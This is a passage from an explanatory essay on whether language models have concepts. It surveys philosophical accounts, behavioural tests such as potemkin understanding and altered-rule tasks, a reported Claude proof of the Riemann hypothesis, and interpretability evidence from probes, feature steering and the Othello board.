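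Millikan's theory of language, as Grindrod presents it, explains meaning without appealing to intentions. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and listeners, and a new use gets its meaning from that history. If an ant crawling across a beach traces the words "a bat is stuck in the window", the trail means nothing, because the history of those words plays no part in why the ant traced them. That history does help explain why a model writes them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, but only because it preserves what the writer meant, and a model usually writes new sentences. Millikan can answer that the words in a new sentence still have their history. This answer works better for "spider" than for "he" or "tall", where something has to settle who or what the speaker has in mind.

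Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about the text that models write, a system whose words were meaningless could still have concepts, just as someone who talks nonsense in their sleep does. People can also learn things from the text by treating it *as if* someone had meant it, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call giving it "ersatz meaning".

### Degrees and opposite verdicts

The accounts disagree about whether having a concept comes in degrees and about whether particular models have concepts. The table compares a model trained only to predict text with a chatbot that also accepts photographs as input.

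| Account | Does it allow degrees? | Text-only model | Chatbot with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (Brandom) | Yes for inferences, less clearly for standing as a speaker | No | Possibly |
| Recombination (Evans) | Not in Evans's version, but later ones do | Depends on tests | Depends on tests |
| Possession conditions (Peacocke) | No | Possibly for "and", no for "red" | Possibly for "and", unclear for "red" |
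| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Yes | In part | More fully |
| Recognising the same thing (Millikan) | Yes | In part, through what people write | More fully |
| Function (Butlin in 2021) | No | No | Yes, if its job concerns the world |
| Community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intention (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No | No | No |

For Piantadosi and Hill, the text-only model already has part of the concept of a spider and gains more of it with each new connection it learns. On Butlin's 2021 view, the model has none of the concept, however many connections it has learned, because its job is only to continue text. Mandelkern and Linzen would say that its word "spider" refers to spiders, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say the word means nothing. Views divide differently over the medical chatbot, because Butlin's argument allows it to share the concept of a headache,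 while Hattiangadi and Schoubye still deny that its words about headaches mean anything.

People could agree about every activation in a model and every answer it gives, and still disagree about whether it has concepts. More experiments would help show whether a model meets the requirements for inference, recombination, conceptual role and recognising the same thing, because these depend on what the model can do and how its internal states are related. Experiments would help much less with the community requirement, which depends on where the model's words came from.

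## Why correct answers are weak evidence, and which tests do better

People usually judge whether a model has a concept by its answers. That works fairly well with other people, but language models learn from text by people who already had the concepts. Most questions an examiner would think to ask about spiders appear in similar form somewhere in that text, along with the answers. A model that gets them right may have the concept of a spider, or it may only be repeating what people with the concept tend to write.

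Even a question that seems to need understanding can have a shortcut. Suppose a tree has fallen on a roof and "it" now needs repairing. People know that "it" is the roof because they know what falling trees do to roofs. But as Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains, people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can get the answer from the words alone. The article also mentions a study of 11 models in which changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice exam could change the results, though the order shouldn't matter to anyone who knows the answers.

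A single right answer can also be luck. *BrainBench* (2026) compares how often models answered commonsense questions correctly with how consistently they did so when asked again. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 80.3% for accuracy and 74.0% for consistency. The older and smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 39.7% and 24.0%.

### Searle's room and Block's table

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rules specify. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer only does what he does in the room.

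A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system. A single brain cell doesn't understand Chinese either, so perhaps the room as a whole does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. But his head might then contain a second system that understands Chinese even though the English-speaking Searle does not. In any case, Searle's argument doesn't help much in designing a test. The room passes every test by stipulation, and if Searle is right, nothing researchers discover about a program's steps could show that it understands.

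Blockhead, the machine in Ned Block's 1981 paper, looks up its replies in a table of every sensible conversation of a certain length. Its programmers wrote the table in advance, so any intelligence in the replies is theirs. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are. This conclusion is narrower than Searle's because it leaves open whether a program that worked differently could be intelligent. It therefore matters whether a language model works like Block's table.

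### Why a model can't be a table

If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

This is about 10⁹⁴, far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Twenty tokens make roughly one sentence, so no model can store an entry for every possible sentence.

Most of those strings are nonsense, and Block's machine needs only the sensible ones. If only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible strings. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so there would be about six million sensible strings for every bit. For a conversation of 200 tokens, there would be 10²⁰⁰ sensible strings.

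The arithmetic rules out a table but not a large collection of shallow rules, because one short rule can cover an enormous number of sentences. For example, a model might write "eight" whenever someone asks how many legs something has and the question contains a word that often appears near "web". This rule gives the right answer for tarantulas, wolf spiders and thousands of other species, but the wrong one for web designers. A trillion weights leave room for a million such rules with a million weights each, and that collection could answer most of the questions people actually ask.

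Shallow rules and concepts both save space, so we can't tell from a model's size which it has. Rules and concepts should fail on different questions, so unusual questions are more informative than common ones. But the difference may not be sharp. If someone kept adding rules until the rules correctly handled web designers, toy spiders and spiders that had lost a leg, they would start to look like what Piantadosi and Hill mean by a conceptual role.

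### What "stochastic parrots" meant

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Much of the paper is about the problems with building ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from the web. It also claims that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers find the result meaningful because they are used to assuming that whoever wrote a text meant something by it.

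Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply that the slogan doesn't identify a fundamental limit. Like Millière and Buckner, they argue that learning to predict tokens doesn't limit a model to predicting tokens. They also point out that people seldom check what they know against the world directly. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, they argue that earlier knowledge can be as good a basis for new knowledge as observation, and that centuries of writing contain a great deal of knowledge.

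The first point is right. The second is a less convincing reply to Bender and Gebru, because someone who learns from an encyclopaedia already understands its words, and the dispute is about whether a model does. Gomes and Shyam also mention a more useful difference between the two views, which makes the parrot claim testable. If a model is only a parrot, there is no reason to expect its internal states to represent concepts that carry over to new cases.

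### Students who can recite

People can also give correct answers without having the concept. The physicist Richard Feynman, who taught in Brazil in the early 1950s, describes such students in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). He asked them how to work out the direction of a polarising filter, which lets through only light waves that vibrate in one direction, and suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside. Nobody could answer. When he asked about Brewster's angle, they recited that it is the angle at which light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised. They had never connected that phrase with water.

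In his 2007 essay "Guessing the Teacher's Password", Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "password" for an answer that a student repeats without understanding it. In his example, a teacher has just turned around a metal plate beside a radiator. The teacher asks students, who don't know this, why the plate is warmer on the side facing away from the radiator. A student who has heard the phrase in class might answer "because of heat conduction". But the student would have said the same if the near side had been warmer, so the phrase explains nothing.

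In another 2007 essay, "Truly Part of You", Yudkowsky suggests asking whether you could work something out again if you forgot it. Someone who sees that a triangle is half of a parallelogram could work out the formula for its area again, but someone who has only memorised the formula could not. Researchers could try a similar test on a language model by removing everything about a subject from its training text, training it again, and checking whether it works out what the missing passages said. This would be expensive for a large model, and they could easily overlook a passage that gives the answer away.

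Teachers still trust exams because a few questions usually expose a student who has only memorised phrases. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this is also true of models.

### Potemkin understanding

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways like this one, so a few questions are enough to reveal a misunderstanding. A model might misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, and the same questions could then fail to reveal it.

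To state this precisely, they define an interpretation f as a function that gives each definition or example x the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of all interpretations that a person might have. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions for which

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation is still not f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements with nothing behind their fronts. Mancoridis and colleagues say that exams for people are valid for models if models have the same possible interpretations as people. It would be enough for models to have no possible interpretations that people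 lack.

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the analogy, 9 concepts from game theory, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by sorting examples from non-examples, writing new examples that met extra conditions, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

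In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and said so when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers.

They also measured how often a model disagrees with itself, whether or not it is right, which they call incoherence. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether each was an example. They doubled the error rates for sorting and incoherence so that guessing would score 1, but the table gives the undoubled rates.

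| Model | Wrong when sorting | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% | |

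Guessing would give 50% in the sorting and self-disagreement columns. Two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, did not do the sorting, writing or editing tasks. On the self-disagreement test, o1-mini disagreed with itself 8% of the time and o3-mini about 2%.

These models were much better at defining concepts than at using them, so a correct definition was a poor guide to what else a model could do. When Mancoridis and colleagues also required a model to sort some examples correctly, the combined test predicted its further answers only slightly better than the definition alone.

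### How much the failures show

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so it isn't obvious that a correct definition is a keystone even for people. The example of Feynman's students supports this objection. The post also complains that the doubling makes the results look worse, but it halves the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers hadn't doubled. Its writer still accepts that people would probably make fewer mistakes than the models did.

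Some of the tasks also tested more than the concept. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. A model might have to invent a game with nine outcomes, exactly four of them Pareto optimal, without using any number twice. Someone who knows what the term means could still make a mistake. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, whereas Claude 3.5 passed every writing task on psychological biases. Tasks on rhymes and syllables raise a different problem, because a model receives words as tokens rather than sounds.

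Incoherence is harder to dismiss, because the model's answers are checked against each other rather than against an outside standard. But consistent answers can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, yet it got about half of its edits wrong.

The researchers' second, automated test has another weakness. Models answered exam questions, wrote related questions, and produced a correct answer and a subtly wrong one to each. They then graded these answers, and 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. The researchers call their rate a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because any mismatch means the model went wrong in either answering or grading. But adding a subtle error is a separate task. If a model tries to add one and fails, then correctly grades the answer as right, the test counts this as a misunderstanding of the subject.

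All the models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026. The closest thing to a rerun is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested the self-consistency of ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Models were asked to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the ten models together scored 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. When it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct and then answer it, it scored 0.13, which is not clearly better than chance.

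So GPT-5.2 still disagreed with itself, but the results depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o, which had the worst incoherence score in 2025, agreed with itself almost perfectly on several of the new tests. Those tests used different concepts and prompts, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a model may simply tend to say yes.

They then compared consistency with medical errors that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models were more likely to repeat the errors, even after controlling for medical exam scores. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept didn't predict more errors. A model that always applies the same wrong idea would pass a consistency test, so these tests are better for finding confusion than for confirming understanding.

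### What other tests can rule out

Definitions are easy to memorise, and researchers have tried several other kinds of test. Each provides evidence against a different explanation of a model's success.

| Design | What success counts against | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the usual rules of a task | Memorised answers to the usual version | A learned procedure for handling rule changes of that kind |
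| Defining an unfamiliar concept in the prompt | Recall of how people use the word | Piecing an answer together from the wording of the definition |
| Comparing judgements of what is typical | A very different idea from people's of what belongs at the centre of a category | Associations, since typical examples often appear near the category's name |
| Following one simple rule for a long time | Rules that work only for short cases | Whether the model can use the concept for anything else |

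### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave models 11 familiar tasks and then changed the rules. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where 35 + 46 is 82 instead of the usual 81 because a column carries over at nine instead of ten. In other tasks, the knights and bishops on a chessboard had swapped places, or counting in a programming language started from one instead of zero.

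A model might fail because it hasn't understood the new rule, so the researchers added an easy check. For base 9, they tested whether the model knew that 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. On some tasks, models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to almost zero.

Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But the models also scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that were better at a normal task were usually better at the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting are a matter of degree, which seems right. They also admit that base 9 may just be harder, and that some of the altered versions may have been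 in the training text.

Smaller models showed a similar weakness two years later. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model with seven billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the rules in the problems contradicted what it had memorised, and the score of a model with three billion weights fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

Research on one letter puzzle shows how quickly such results go out of date. The puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet, such as one beginning m, q, a, t, z. If "mqa" becomes "mqt", what does "qat" become? The answer is "qaz", because the last letter moves one place along the scrambled alphabet. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) summarise the dispute in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at letter puzzles like this one. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell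 found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with a changed alphabet, while people did about as well as before. Webb and colleagues replied in 2025 that models did better if they could run code to help with counting.

In November 2026, Long and colleagues gave newer models 1,200 of these puzzles each. Half used letters next to each other in the scrambled alphabet, and half used letters two places apart.

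| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on the harder version in an earlier study. The failures of 2024 are therefore not good evidence about the best current models. Some models still fail, though. On the harder puzzles that required correcting one wrong letter in a sequence, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%.

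GPT-5.4 can't be relying on the order of the ordinary alphabet, since that order gives the wrong answers. It seems to have a general grasp of "the next one along", at least for lists of letters. However, Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet. This type of puzzle has also been public for years, so a model could have trained on similar ones without learning anything it could use elsewhere.

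### New concepts in the prompt

Suppose someone tells a model that a "blicket" is any container that is heavier empty than its usual contents. No text can have contained the answer to whether a perfume bottle is a blicket, because nobody had the concept before, so the model has to apply the definition to what it has learned about perfume bottles. A tester could then ask what happens to a blicket's weight when it is emptied, or whether a blicket could float, to see whether the model can draw conclusions from the concept as well as sort examples. Models can make sense of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's nonsense words, which suggests that they can pick up unfamiliar terms, but this doesn't test whether they can use a new concept in these ways.

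*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) comes closer, because it compares how well models judge whether given items satisfy a stated rule with how well they list the items that do. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 out of 1 for listing acceptable strings of characters, 0.26 below its score for judging strings. With reasoning switched on, its listing score rose to 0.98 and the gap almost vanished. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 for listing with reasoning, 0.035 below its judging score.

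It is therefore risky to conclude that a model lacks a concept because it uses it well in one task and badly in another. GPT-5.1 was evidently able to apply the rule but needed more steps to produce a complete list. People also find it easier to recognise a prime number than to list all the primes below 500. The result covers simple rules about strings, and both models still had trouble with computer code when reasoning was off.

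A test also has to include cases where the right answer is yes. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught 96.2% of false definitions of software terms. That result alone would look like expert knowledge, but the model also rejected 83.7% of correct definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 did not show this pattern, but it caught only 63.0% of the false definitions.

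### Typical and untypical birds

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. If a model has the same concept of a bird as people do, one might expect it to show the same pattern.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared over 40 models with people's ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped the items by how similar their vectors were and checked whether the groups matched people's categories. At each model's best layer, the match averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. To measure typicality, they compared the vector for each item with the vector for its category:

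similarity(robin, bird) = (r · b) / (|r| |b|)

Here r and b are the two vectors, and their similarity is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. If models shared people's sense of what is typical, the similarity should be higher for robins than for penguins. For most models, the correlation between these similarities and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure. The evidence about internal structure is limited, because the typicality results come mainly from the input vectors, before any layer has processed them, and the study couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Much simpler programs also capture the boundaries. Word2Vec and GloVe, from 2013 and 2014, learn which words occur near each other, and they matched people's categories about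 as well as many modern models did. Sorting words into categories in this way therefore can't show whether a model has a concept or only associations between words.

Results are more mixed when models are asked for their judgements. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models estimated how likely a member of a category is to have a given feature. Their estimates had a correlation with people's of between 0.38 and 0.85, depending on the model. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal states of Llama 3 70B to predict how people rate things on many kinds of features, and found that the model diverged from people on some visual features.

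Models seem to be worse at judging which events are typical. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compares people with 28 combinations of model and prompt. Only GPT-5.4 with a chain of thought scored above 0.4 on both measures of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One possible reason is that people seldom write about routine events, such as a passenger thanking a bus driver.

Agreement about which examples are typical is a poor test of whether someone has a concept at all. Someone at an Antarctic research station might think of penguins first and still know what a bird is. Agreement is also weak evidence that a model has the concept, because "robin" and "bird" often occur together and a model could learn the ranking from that. These studies are better evidence about whether a model's concepts resemble people's.

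### Following a rule for a long time

Anyone who understands "add one for each item" can see that the rule works for a list of any length. For *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested more than a hundred model versions by having them count repeated symbols, such as "a, a, a", in longer and longer lists. Every model had a limit, far below the length of text it could take in. The models were almost always exactly right up to that limit, but beyond it their answers were suddenly far off, and often round numbers such as 500.

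Extra reasoning helped little, even when models used several times as many tokens. GPT-5.4-mini also counted less accurately when it had to solve a reasoning or coding problem at the same time. Dai and Fan conclude that models count by using up a limited supply of internal states, much as a child runs out of fingers, rather than by applying a general counting rule.

The sudden jump suggests that models count differently from people, who are more likely to be off by two or three when they lose their place. It is weaker evidence about whether models have the concept of a number. A child who runs out of fingers at ten may know that eleven comes next. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish people's ability to apply a rule from their success in applying it within a limited time. A tester could separate the two in a model by asking it to explain how to check a long count, or by letting it write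 a program to do the counting.

A model can solve nearly every scrambled-alphabet puzzle yet fail to count a row of identical letters. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, argues that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, including infants, animals and people with brain injuries. If this is right, it supports Mancoridis and colleagues' warning about exams designed for people. It would also make a single failure harder to interpret, because a mistake that would reveal deep confusion in a person may have a narrower cause in a model.

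### A proof that nobody had written

The surest way to rule out recall is to ask for something that nobody has ever written. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), has a standard extension to complex numbers outside its original domain. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of ½. The real parts of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution.

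On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version and a proof of the same result for a wider family of functions.

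Claude can't have recalled the proof, because no earlier proof existed. The objection that readers supply the meaning doesn't apply either, because Lean would have rejected a vague argument that only sounded like mathematics. Finding the proof is also a far more demanding version of Yudkowsky's test, which asks only whether someone could rediscover what they once knew.

Mathematics is a favourable case for a text-only learner. Nobody has seen or touched a zero of the zeta function, and much of what mathematicians mean by "zero" or "prime" lies in the logical relations between statements that use those words. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, a system that can use these concepts correctly through a long and original argument has much of what is needed to have them. The proof is strong evidence that Claude can do this.

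A sceptic can still question how much of the work was Claude's. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge may therefore have made some of the choices that needed the best grasp of the concepts. This doubt is reasonable for the early stages but weaker for the end.

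A finished Lean proof may hide any number of confused attempts, because a model can try one step after another and keep whatever passes. But trying steps at random could not have worked, for the same reason that a model can't be a lookup table. With only ten possible steps at each stage, there would already be 10²⁰ ways to take the first twenty, so something must have directed Claude towards promising steps. It may have been a learned feel for which steps tend to succeed in proofs, but mathematicians rely on such a feel too. A sceptic who calls it an association is stretching the word to cover much of what mathematicians would call understanding.

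The sceptic has a stronger case for refusing to generalise from the proof. It doesn't show that Claude's word "spider" refers to spiders, or that Claude would avoid mistakes that even a child can avoid. It doesn't even show how Claude's grasp of the zeta function compares with a mathematician's. To test this, mathematicians could change one of the proof's assumptions and ask Claude, without access to Lean, which steps would fail and whether the theorem could still be saved.

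## What a model's internal workings show about association and concept

A model that has only associations and a model that has a concept could give the same answers, but they should look different inside. The model with only associations should have many separate links, each specific to a particular wording. One link would lead from "spider" to "eight legs", another from "the animal that spins webs" to "eight legs", and a third from the French "araignée" to "huit pattes". Changing one link would not change the others. The model with a concept should have a single internal state that all three phrases activate and that it uses for many tasks, such as counting legs, naming prey and telling spiders from crabs. Changing that state should change all these answers together. A real model could also fall in between, for instance by using one state for English descriptions and another for French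 ones.

### Probes and interventions

The simplest way to look for such a state is to train a probe on a model's activations for texts about spiders and texts about other things. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the vector of activations, and w and b are a direction and a constant that the probe learns. A positive score means that the probe predicts a spider. If it is usually right about new texts, the activations contain information about spiders in a fairly accessible form.

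The result of probing a model depends on which texts the researchers choose. A probe meant to detect politicians may instead detect people in general if none of the contrasting texts mention anyone (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information, as with the probes that read sums from Qwen's activations. Chalmers (2025) mentions the common objection that "correlations are cheap" in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

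Interventions, such as swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude, are stronger evidence because they test whether the model uses a representation. Researchers can also amplify a direction (steering) or copy activations from one text into the processing of another (patching). Almost any large change to the activations will alter the output somehow, so a result is most informative when the output changes in a specific way that the researchers predicted.

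### One state for many descriptions

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it has a single internal state, or "feature", for the many ways a thing can appear. This is close to Millikan's view of concepts. The model has factual understanding when it connects features into facts and keeps track of how things change. It has principled understanding when it finds a rule that covers many facts.

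One example of a feature comes from Anthropic's 2024 research on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The largest list had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in photographs and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". It reached its highest activations only when the text or picture involved that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what its physical form was, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

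This feature activates on a variety of inputs, as one would expect of a concept. The steering result is less informative, because boosting a set of words about the bridge might also make a model talk about it constantly. Swapping "France" for "China" was a better test, since it changed several different answers in the expected way.

Translation allows a more precise test. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two prompts. One asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. One layer at a time, they copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. They did this for 200 pairs of prompts.

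| Layer of the copied vector | What the model then tended to write |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | The Chinese word for "lemon" |
| 12 to 16 | "Limone", the Italian word for "lemon" |
| 17 to 31 | "Libro", the Italian word for "book" |

In the middle layers, the copied vector changed the language of the answer but not its subject. The model apparently determined the language before the subject. It may represent the concept separately from the language, but it could also have a different representation of "book" for each language and determine the language first.

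To decide between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in several languages. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

z(book, language) = z(book) + z(language)

The average over several languages then still contains the whole of z(book), because that part is the same in every language. If the model instead had an unrelated vector for "book" in each language, the average would be a jumble. When the researchers put the average into a prompt about lemons, the model translated "book" correctly, and better than with a vector from a single language. It could also write a definition from the average. The translation results were similar in six other models.

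This is good evidence against separate links for each language, at least for common nouns. Averaging may even have helped by removing ambiguity. The English word "bat" has two meanings, but each of its translations usually has only one. A sceptic can still call the shared vector just a bundle of associations, but those associations would no longer be specific to a wording. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) applies the same method to models at different stages of training to study how these shared representations develop.

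### From descriptions to words

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* gave language models a reverse dictionary task, in which they had to produce a word from its description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3 70B gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after seeing one example and 89.5% after 24. Another 66 models showed similar trends.

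To test whether the model was just looking up answers, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* gave it a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, and then asked it for the word that fit the same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As the researchers added correctly labeled descriptions of other things, it gave the right word more often. This shows that it wasn't simply repeating the prompt. However, a stored link between the description and the right word could produce the same shift once the other examples had made the task clear. The model's answers also got worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the words in a description, which suggests that it used more than the presence of certain words.

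The researchers then measured how similar the model's vectors were for every pair of concepts, and whether these similarities stayed the same when the examples in the prompt changed. They compared each set of similarities with the set from a prompt containing 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one example and 0.97 for prompts with 24, so the relations between concepts were fairly stable.

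These relations also resembled people's judgements. Their correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words are was 0.78, against 0.46 for FastText, an older program that gives each word one fixed vector. The model's vectors predicted which of three pictures people chose as the odd one out 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText's vectors and 33.3% for guessing. These results are correlational, so they are better evidence about how the vectors are organised than about whether the model uses that organisation to answer.

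### Facts and the Othello board

Beckmann and Queloz also cite evidence about how models recall facts. Once a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, later steps can add related information, such as its location in San Francisco. This link could also be called an association, but if the feature responds to photographs and to many languages, the link is not between particular words.

Chalmers describes less encouraging results from an older model, GPT-J. After researchers edited it to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly there to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Edits of this kind also seem to affect "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Links that work in only one direction and for one wording are what we would expect if the model had only associations.

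The best-known evidence about facts that change comes from the board game Othello. Players trap lines of their opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour. One move can flip several discs, so nobody can tell a disc's current colour just from who placed it. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It almost always chose legal moves, even in games whose opening move they had removed from its training data.

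Li compares the model to a crow that hears two people calling out their moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone looks outside and finds that the crow has arranged seeds to match the board. They move a few seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only on the rearranged board.

To look for a representation of the board inside the model, the researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square. Linear probes did badly at telling black discs from white ones, but more complex probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This left room for doubt, because a complex probe might work out part of the board itself. Beckmann and Queloz mention a similar doubt about climate models. A good classifier could find jet streams in a weather simulation, but nobody would say the simulation understands them.

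Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams also edited the activations to change what was on a square, and the model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the model uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

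Later work supports this finding but complicates it. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar boards inside larger language models trained on Othello. In 2024, however, Lin and colleagues found many local rules in the original kind of model. One rule updated certain squares only after a move to A4, and only if particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Other parts of the model tracked how far the game had gone and favoured moves that are common at that stage. Nanda's team also found that the model seemed to rely less on its board near the end of a game. An Othello board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, so these results don't show that a model can keep track of the wider world.

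### A rule for addition and a bag of tricks

Beckmann and Queloz's best example of principled understanding is a tiny transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. The numbers wrap around after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. At first, the model memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

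The researchers found that the model had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it scored each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

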